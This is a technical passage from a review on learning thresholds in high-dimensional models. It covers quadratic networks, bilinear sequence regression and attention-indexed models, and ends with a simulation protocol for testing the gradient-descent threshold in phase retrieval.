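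1 − 2α₂ = (4π²t/3) ∫ ρ_t(x)³ dx and E = 2α₂κ\*t.

The first equation determines the effective noise level t, and the second converts it into an error. For a very wide teacher, the solution is E = 1 − 2α₂, so linear regression is optimal. For narrower teachers, the error reaches zero at

α₂ = κ\* − κ\*²/2 if κ\* ≤ 1, and α₂ = 1/2 otherwise.

This agrees with a count of the degrees of freedom. The teacher has m\*d weights, but about m\*²/2 of their combinations only rotate the neurons. At d = 100 and κ\* = 0.5, subtracting 1,225 rotations from 5,000 weights leaves 3,775 degrees of freedom, close to the 3,750 samples given by the formula (α₂ = 0.375). Just below this threshold, the error rises at a rate of 2 per unit decrease in α₂, so it is about 0.05 at α₂ = 0.35, where linear regression has an error of 0.3.

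A version of AMP called GAMP-RIE reaches the optimal error. At each step, it keeps the eigenvectors of a noisy estimate of M\* and moves each eigenvalue λ to λ − 2t h(λ), where h(λ) is the average of 1/(λ − μ) over the eigenvalues μ, to correct for how noise spreads the eigenvalues out. Maillard and colleagues found a single fixed point of state evolution in every case they examined, so they saw no sign of a hard phase like the one for perfect recovery in phase retrieval. Simulations at d = 100 and 200 agree well with the predicted errors.

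The formula for the error comes from the replica method. Maillard and colleagues also outline a proof, but two of its three steps are still conjectures. One conjecture is that replacing the matrices xxᵀ − I with Gaussian matrices does not change the result.

### Averaging gradient descent over starting points

Maillard and colleagues also ran gradient descent on the squared loss with a student as wide as the teacher, at κ = κ\* = 0.5. They drew the initial weights from the prior. Without label noise, a single run had almost exactly twice the optimal error. When they averaged the results of 64 runs on the same data, the error matched the optimum.

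We would expect a factor of two if each run returned a random sample from the posterior. The true matrix and the sample would then deviate independently from the posterior mean, each by the optimal error on average, and the two errors would add. Averaging many samples removes the sample's error. The optimal error reaches zero at α₂ = 0.375, so a single run, with twice that error, also achieves perfect recovery there.

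Maillard and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent samples the posterior in this model, although nothing in the algorithm guarantees this and the loss is not convex at this width. They argue heuristically that the data determine some components of the matrix and the random initialization determines the rest, which then cancel in the average.

With label noise, averaged gradient descent no longer matches the optimum. It is close to optimal when samples are few but falls behind as α₂ grows. In the noisy example, gradient descent reached the same function from every starting point when α₂ was above about 0.3, so averaging changed nothing. Adding an ℓ₂ penalty on the weights did not close the gap either.

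### Students that are wider than the teacher

In practice, the teacher's width is unknown. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) therefore let the student's width κ differ from the teacher's width κ\*. They derive DMFT equations for gradient flow that still contain the student's whole d × m weight matrix, which they doubt a few scalar quantities could replace.

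With an ℓ₂ penalty, they assume that the flow's memory becomes short at late times. Training then ends as if the student had seen M\* + √ξ G directly. Without label noise, ξ depends on the student's error in the same way as t depends on the optimal error. The student subtracts a constant from every eigenvalue and keeps at most m of those that remain positive, which removes noise more crudely than the smooth correction in GAMP-RIE. Simulations closely match the predicted errors and eigenvalue distributions.

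Without a penalty, the final error can depend on the size of the initial weights, so the assumption of short memory fails. Martin and colleagues instead conjecture, from many simulations, that gradient flow achieves perfect recovery when α₂ exceeds the smaller of

κ − κ²/2 and α_inter.

The first number counts the student's degrees of freedom. The second is the interpolation threshold, above which the solution seems to be the only one in its neighborhood that fits all the labels. For κ\* ≤ κ ≤ 1 and noiseless labels, it is

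α_inter = κ\* − κ\*²/2 + ½(1 − κ\*)² J,

where J is the integral of x² over part of the semicircle distribution, namely the positive values among its top fraction (κ − κ\*)/(1 − κ\*). The J term accounts for the spare neurons, which can add a positive matrix in directions that the teacher does not use.

If κ = κ\* = 0.5, there are no spare neurons and J = 0. Both numbers are then 0.375, which is also the Bayes-optimal threshold. The table lists the formulas' values for wider students of the same teacher. Its last column gives the threshold for a penalty that tends to zero after training has converged.

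| Student width κ | κ − κ²/2 | α_inter | Threshold, no penalty | Threshold, vanishing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.55 | 0.399 | 0.408 | 0.399 | 0.405 |
| 0.6 | 0.420 | 0.426 | 0.420 | 0.418 |
| 0.75 | 0.469 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.422 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.422 |

Extra width raises the number of samples needed by at most 17% here, and widening the student beyond κ = (1 + κ\*)/2 = 0.75 does not raise it further. Below κ of about 0.63, the count of degrees of freedom is the smaller number. Gradient flow then finds the teacher even though other solutions nearby also fit the data. In phase retrieval, extra neurons help the student escape traps, but in this model a student of the right width already reaches the optimum, and extra neurons only add degrees of freedom that the data must constrain.

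A small penalty matters most when the teacher is narrow. As κ\* tends to 0, a student with κ ≥ 1/2 needs α₂ = 1/4 without a penalty, but the threshold with a vanishing penalty tends to zero. The penalty favors matrices with a small trace, which tend to have low rank among the positive matrices that fit the data.

The thresholds for a vanishing penalty follow from equations that rest on the short-memory assumption, while those without a penalty summarize simulations, mostly at d = 100. Both rely on treating the matrices xxᵀ − I as Gaussian, which Martin and colleagues support with simulations and an incomplete proof. The conjecture cannot extend to a single neuron, because for small κ = κ\* it gives about one sample per weight, while gradient descent on phase retrieval, the single-neuron case, needs several. It is unknown where the behavior changes between small κ and a single neuron.

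### Bilinear sequence regression

A similar model describes learning from long sequences. In Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear Sequence Regression*, each input is a matrix X with one row for each of L tokens and one column for each of d embedding dimensions. The label is a weighted sum of its entries,

y = Σ_{a,i} X_ai M\*_ia / √(Ld), with M\* = U\*V\*/√r,

where U\* has r columns and acts on the embedding, while V\* acts on the positions in the sequence. Erba and colleagues motivate the model as what remains of a simple transformer when only its skip connections are active. They count samples by n/(dL), which equals α₂ if L = d. The rest of this discussion assumes L = d and r = κd.

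Erba and colleagues state explicitly that the weak-recovery threshold is zero for any κ > 0, although a positive one exists if r stays fixed. Without label noise, the optimal estimator achieves perfect recovery at

α₂ = κ(2 − κ) for κ < 1.

At κ = 0.2, this is 0.36. Linear regression on the flattened input does not use the low rank and needs α₂ = 1. A standard convex method needs about 0.57. It chooses the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) among those that fit the data.

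GAMP-RIE, adapted to this model, matches the optimal error in simulations with d = L = 100, both with and without label noise. Erba and colleagues saw no sign of a hard phase, but they had to slow down the algorithm's updates and tune the scale of its initial values to make it converge well.

Gradient descent on U and V behaves as it does in quadratic networks. At κ = 0.2 and without label noise, a single run initialized from the prior has twice the optimal error, while an average over 32 runs matches GAMP-RIE. This required tuning the learning rate separately for each α₂. With label noise of variance 0.5, the average does not reach the optimal error, and all runs converge to the same estimate for α₂ above about 1.

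A single run of gradient descent does better when it starts from small weights. With an initial variance of 10⁻⁴ and d = L = 50, its error was only slightly above the optimum. At α₂ = 0.45, it recovered the teacher while the nuclear-norm method failed, although earlier work had suggested that small initial weights lead gradient descent to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. When Erba and colleagues started gradient descent at the nuclear-norm solution, it moved away and reached a lower error. All of these results for gradient descent are numerical.

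### Attention matrices under one-pass SGD

In the two models above, the label is linear in the hidden matrix. An attention layer instead applies a nonlinear function to the scores xᵢᵀMxⱼ/√d, where xᵢ and xⱼ are tokens. In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026) study such layers when the rank of M can grow with d, unlike in the previous section. The number of tokens is fixed, and the student learns by one-pass SGD from the labels of a teacher with matrix M\*.

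The student can train the entries of M directly, or it can parameterize M as WWᵀ (tied attention) or UVᵀ (untied attention). The choice affects whether SGD can escape an uninformative initialization.

The information exponent hinders direct training. With one token and the activation z² − 1 or z³ − 3z, the average gradient at zero overlap has no component towards M\*. In simulations at d = 400, direct training stayed near its uninformative start with both activations but learned quickly with a linear one.

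Tied attention avoids this problem because WWᵀ always has a positive trace. With a single token, the student's and the teacher's scores both contain a multiple of the input's squared length, so they are correlated before training. If both matrices come from independent square Gaussian W, the correlation is 1/2. The average gradient is then non-zero even for activations with a high information exponent, because their contribution to it is a power of 1/2 instead of a power of a vanishing overlap. Xu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on this gradient, weak recovery occurs after order d² log d samples. They measure weak recovery by the overlap between the two matrices after subtracting each one's multiple of the identity.

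The logarithm arises because the theorem requires steps no larger than about 1/(d log d). In phase retrieval it comes from amplifying a tiny initial overlap, but here the overlap starts to grow at a constant rate. The result establishes the power of d but leaves open whether a fixed α₂ would be enough.

### Fast and slow phases in untied attention

Untied attention, whose weight matrix is a product UVᵀ that need not have a positive trace, learns in two phases. Each SGD step of size γ changes the mean of the student's score by order γ, but its overlap with the teacher only by order γ/d. With the largest allowed steps, the mean settles after order d log d samples, while the overlap takes order d² log d. Ignoring constants, these are about 5,000 and 4 million samples at d = 800.

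In the fast phase, the overlap stays near zero and the mean moves to a value that minimizes the loss. In the slow phase, the mean follows this minimum while the matrices change. Whether the student learns anything on this scale depends on the gradient at the end of the fast phase. For a single token and squared loss, a non-zero gradient requires

E[σ′(Z)] E[σ\*′(Z\*)] ≠ 0,

where σ and σ\* are the activations of student and teacher, and Z and Z\* are their scores. If the product is non-zero after the fast phase, weak recovery takes order d² log d samples. If the gradient towards the teacher vanishes at every uninformative state, weak recovery does not occur on that scale.

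The fast phase can make the first factor nonzero when it starts at zero. For example, a student with σ(z) = z³ + z² − 3z − 1 and a score of mean 0 and variance 1 starts with an average slope of zero. If the teacher is linear and its score has mean 0, minimizing the loss over the mean of the student's score moves that mean to about −0.33. The average slope there is also about −0.33, so the slow phase can begin. But the fast phase cannot change the second factor, because the teacher is fixed. If σ\*(z) = z² − 1 and the teacher's score has mean 0, the second factor is zero for every student.

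Xu and colleagues prove these statements for sufficiently strong weight decay. For untied attention, they also assume that the loss is locally convex in the mean. Their simulations showed the predicted behavior even without weight decay. At d = 800, an untied student learned quickly with a linear activation, more slowly with z² − 1 and slowest with z³ − 3z.

The number of samples the slow cases need is an open question. If the score behaves like a projection in d² dimensions, the earlier rule for one-pass SGD suggests on the order of d⁴ samples for an information exponent of 3. At d = 800, that would be about 4 × 10¹¹ samples.

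## Checking a threshold in simulation

Most predictions of α_GD depend on unproved steps, so simulations are the main evidence for or against them. A threshold is defined in the limit of infinite d, but simulations of gradient descent on phase retrieval rarely go beyond d of about 10,000. The aim is therefore to measure how the success rate changes with d.

### Measuring the success rate

The first choice is how large the final overlap must be to count as a success. For weak recovery, the cutoff should be well above chance and the same at every d. Montanari and Wang use 1/2, while Bonnaire and colleagues use 0.99. For phase retrieval from a random start, the cutoff makes little difference, because runs that find the signal usually go on to recover it perfectly.

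With other starting points, a cutoff of 0.99 can give the threshold for perfect recovery instead of the one for weak recovery. Bonnaire and colleagues also started gradient descent along the lowest eigenvector of the initial Hessian, using the normalized loss with a = 1. Weak recovery then began at α = 1.13, but the final overlap reached 0.99 only above about α = 2.14. A histogram of final overlaps shows this problem, because many runs end well above chance but below 1.

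Each run needs new inputs, a new hidden direction and a new starting point. With R runs, a measured success rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/R), which at p = 1/2 is 0.065 for 60 runs and 0.022 for 500. If the success rate rises by 0.8 per unit of α, the estimate of the α at which half the runs succeed has a standard error of about 0.08 with 60 runs. Small dimensions need more runs because their results fluctuate more. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used 500 runs at d = 8,192 and 125,000 at d = 32.

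The next step is to plot the success rate against α, with one curve for each dimension. As d grows, the success rate should tend to 0 below a true threshold and to 1 above it. The curves therefore become steeper, and in the simplest case they all cross near the threshold. Steepening alone doesn't establish a finite threshold, since a curve can steepen while it moves to the right, so it helps to also plot the half-success point against log d. If there is a finite threshold, this plot eventually levels off. If it keeps rising in a straight line, the method needs a number of samples proportional to d log d.

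Fluctuations provide a second estimate of the threshold. In phase retrieval runs, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues measured the overlap between w\* and the lowest eigenvector of the Hessian when the loss reached the level of the threshold states. The spread of this overlap across runs peaked at the transition, and the peak became more pronounced as d grew. *Asymptotic Dynamics of Alternating Minimization for Bilinear Regression* (2024) uses the squared difference between measured and predicted overlaps, summed over the first 20 iterations. This sum also peaks near critical points, and the peaks become lower and sharper in larger systems.

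### Early escape in phase retrieval

For the normalized loss with a = 1, Bonnaire and colleagues predict α_GD = 6.55, but they also show a run at d = 2,048 and α = 3.1 that recovered the signal perfectly. Its loss fell quickly to a plateau, stayed there for most of the run, and then dropped to zero.

This run's overlap had already grown to about 0.4 by the time it settled on the plateau. At α = 3.1, the state it reached still had a downward direction towards the signal, whereas the threshold states with zero overlap are stable. The loss alone makes it look as if the run got stuck in the threshold states and then escaped.

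The run succeeded by using the downward direction that the Hessian has early in training. While this direction exists, the overlap grows roughly as

e^{ct}/√d,

where c depends on the curvature. At d = 2,048, growing from a chance overlap of 0.022 to 0.4 takes about 2.9 growth times, where one growth time is 1/c. If the direction lasts that long, the run escapes before the trap forms.

The direction lasts longer at larger α, and above α = 6.55 it no longer disappears. For each d, runs start to succeed near the α at which the direction's lifetime equals the escape time. The escape time grows with log d, so this apparent threshold rises with d and should approach 6.55 from below.

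Simulations by Bonnaire and colleagues are consistent with this. Their success curves for random starts at d = 512, 1,024 and 2,048 do not clearly cross. Between d = 256 and d = 8,192, the α needed for any given success rate rises with log d.

This drift is hard to interpret because it would look the same if gradient descent needed d log d samples. The theory predicts that the drift eventually stops, but log d increases only from 5.5 to 9.0 over the tested range. The table shows that a larger simulation would help little.

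| d | Chance overlap | log d | Growth times to reach an overlap of 0.5 | Entries in the data matrix at α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 600 million |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 60 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 6 trillion |

Increasing d from 1,000 to 1,000,000 makes the data matrix a million times larger but only doubles log d. If the early direction lasts for 6.2 growth times at some α, runs can use it for d up to about a million. Each additional growth time multiplies this maximum d by about 7.4. Reaching the infinite-dimensional limit can therefore require dimensions that grow exponentially with the training time, as *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* notes.

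### Holding the overlap at zero

The constrained start described earlier, which holds the overlap at zero before releasing it, removes most of this effect because the early direction has disappeared by the time of release. The gradient still has a small component along w\* because the data are finite, so the overlap can start to grow if the trapping state has a downward direction towards the signal. The procedure requires knowing w\*, so it can test the theory but can't be used for training.

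With this start, the success curves for d = 512, 1,024 and 2,048 came together near α = 5.5. Bonnaire and colleagues checked whether their settings could explain the difference from 6.55. At d = 512, holding the overlap at zero for any time above 30,000 steps gave the same success rates. Making the steps ten times smaller, with the same total training time, moved the transition only to about 5.65, within the error bars.

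For a = 0.1, the curves cross at about 4.5, close to the predicted 4.65. For a = 1, the simulations support a finite threshold but do not confirm its value. Their results are closer to the Kac–Rice estimate of 5.94.

### Other sources of error

Escape takes a time of order log d, so a fixed step limit stops more runs too early as d grows. This makes the measured threshold drift upwards, just as early escape does. The three phase-retrieval studies therefore used step limits proportional to log₂ d, with factors between 1,500 and 12,000.

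Even this can be too short near the threshold, where escape becomes very slow. In the spiked matrix-tensor model, for example, halving the distance to the threshold makes escape take about four times as long. Escape time also depends on the starting point. One random start in ten has an overlap below 0.13/√d and needs about two more growth times than a start at 1/√d. *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization* (2018) notes that the initial overlap is at least about 1/√(d log d) with probability tending to 1, so the extra delay typically grows much more slowly than log d.

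If doubling the step limit changes the success rate, the limit was too low. A failed run was probably still escaping when it stopped if the Hessian at its final iterate has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector correlates with w\*.

**Chance overlaps at small d.** About a quarter of random guesses have an overlap above 0.2 at d = 32, but only about one in 200,000 does at d = 512. Reporting the best of several neurons also raises the chance level, to about 0.06 for ten neurons at d = 1,000. Chance overlaps can be mistaken for recovery even at very small α. Measuring the overlap with an unrelated random direction shows how common they are.

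Some predictions concern an eigenvector of the Hessian rather than the outcome of training, and finite size blurs these transitions too. In an ordinary BBP transition, the eigenvector's overlap with the signal at the threshold is of order d^{−1/6}, which is about 0.3 at d = 1,000 and still 0.1 at d = 1,000,000. A visible overlap at a single value of d therefore does not show that the signal is above the threshold.

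Discontinuous transitions can mislead more, because a large overlap may appear below the threshold. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) studies matrices whose eigenvalue density falls to zero at the edge as the distance to the edge raised to the power b − 1, with b > 2. Few eigenvalues lie near the edge, so the largest noise eigenvalue is typically about d^{−1/b} below it. An outlier can then stand out even when the signal strength is below the threshold by an amount of order d^{−1/b}.

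For b = 3, this range shrinks from about 0.1 at d = 1,000 to 0.01 at d = 1,000,000, up to constants. In the wide networks of Annesi and colleagues, where the distance is of order 1/log d, the range falls only from 0.14 to 0.07 over the same increase in d.

Success curves that cross below the predicted threshold are one sign of a discontinuous transition in the Hessian. Another is that the overlap varies strongly between samples, because the outlier lies beyond the noise in some samples but not in others. Bocchi and colleagues also tested their theory by plotting the mean overlap against d^{1/b} times the distance from the threshold. With b = 3 and 10,000 samples per point, the curves for different sizes nearly coincided. A jump in gradient descent's final overlap is not evidence of a discontinuous transition in the Hessian, because phase-retrieval runs that escape usually reach an overlap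 of 1 whether or not the transition is discontinuous.

The predicted α_GD for phase retrieval depends strongly on the loss, so a simulation has to use the same loss as the theory it tests. A mismatch in the loss causes a disagreement that does not shrink with d. The transition near α = 6 for a GeLU neuron is close to the 6.55 predicted for the normalized loss with a = 1, but it does not support that prediction, because both the activation and the loss are different. The step size and any constraint on the length of the weights also have to match the theory. *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes* (2021) uses a theoretical curve as a baseline to show that its phase-retrieval results are not due to finite size or the learning rate.

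The loss is an unreliable substitute for the overlap. A trapped run can fit its training labels closely with zero overlap, so a low training loss is not evidence of recovery. Test loss can also mislead. For unit weights and the loss without a denominator, an overlap of 0.1 lowers the test loss by only 1%. If the weights are free to shrink, however, reducing their length to 0.58 lowers the test loss from 4 to 2.67 without any overlap.

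### A protocol for phase retrieval

The following protocol tests the prediction α_GD = 6.55 for noiseless phase retrieval, using gradient descent on the sphere and the normalized loss with a = 1.

1. Use d = 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192.
2. Scan α from 2 to 9 in steps of 0.5, then in steps of 0.2 where the success rate is between 0.05 and 0.95.
3. Do 500 runs per point, with new inputs, a new w\* and a new starting point each time. Batches of 100 runs took Bonnaire and colleagues between 15 minutes and 16 hours. At the slow end, ten values of α would take about a month on one machine, so the largest dimension may need a coarser scan.
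4. Run the whole experiment from random starts, then repeat it with the overlap held at zero for 60,000 steps before release.
5. Use a step size of 0.006, in the units of Bonnaire and colleagues. Repeat a few points with steps ten times smaller and ten times as many of them, including those in the holding phase.
6. Stop a run when its overlap exceeds 0.99 or after 9,000 log₂ d steps, which is 81,000 at d = 512 and 117,000 at d = 8,192. Near the half-success point, repeat with twice the limit.
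7. Count a final overlap of at least 0.5 as weak recovery, and report the share of runs above 0.99 separately.
8. For failed runs, record the final overlap multiplied by √d, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and its eigenvector's overlap with w\*. The first number should stay roughly constant as d grows if the runs end at chance.

The runs released from zero overlap are the main test, because early escape affects the random starts at all of these dimensions.

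| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| After release from zero overlap, the curves steepen and their crossing point moves from about 5.5 towards 6.55 | Supports the prediction |
| After release, the curves steepen but keep crossing near 5.5 | Supports a finite threshold, but suggests that 6.55 is too high |
| After release, the half-success point rises by the same amount with each doubling of d and passes 6.55 | Evidence against the prediction, and possibly against any finite threshold |
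| From random starts, runs succeed below 6.55, at an α that rises with log d | Expected from early escape, so not evidence against the prediction |
| From random starts, the half-success point is clearly above 6.55 even with longer runs | Evidence against the prediction |
| At α = 8, most runs stay trapped and their Hessians have no downward direction correlated with w\* | Evidence against both the value and the proposed mechanism |
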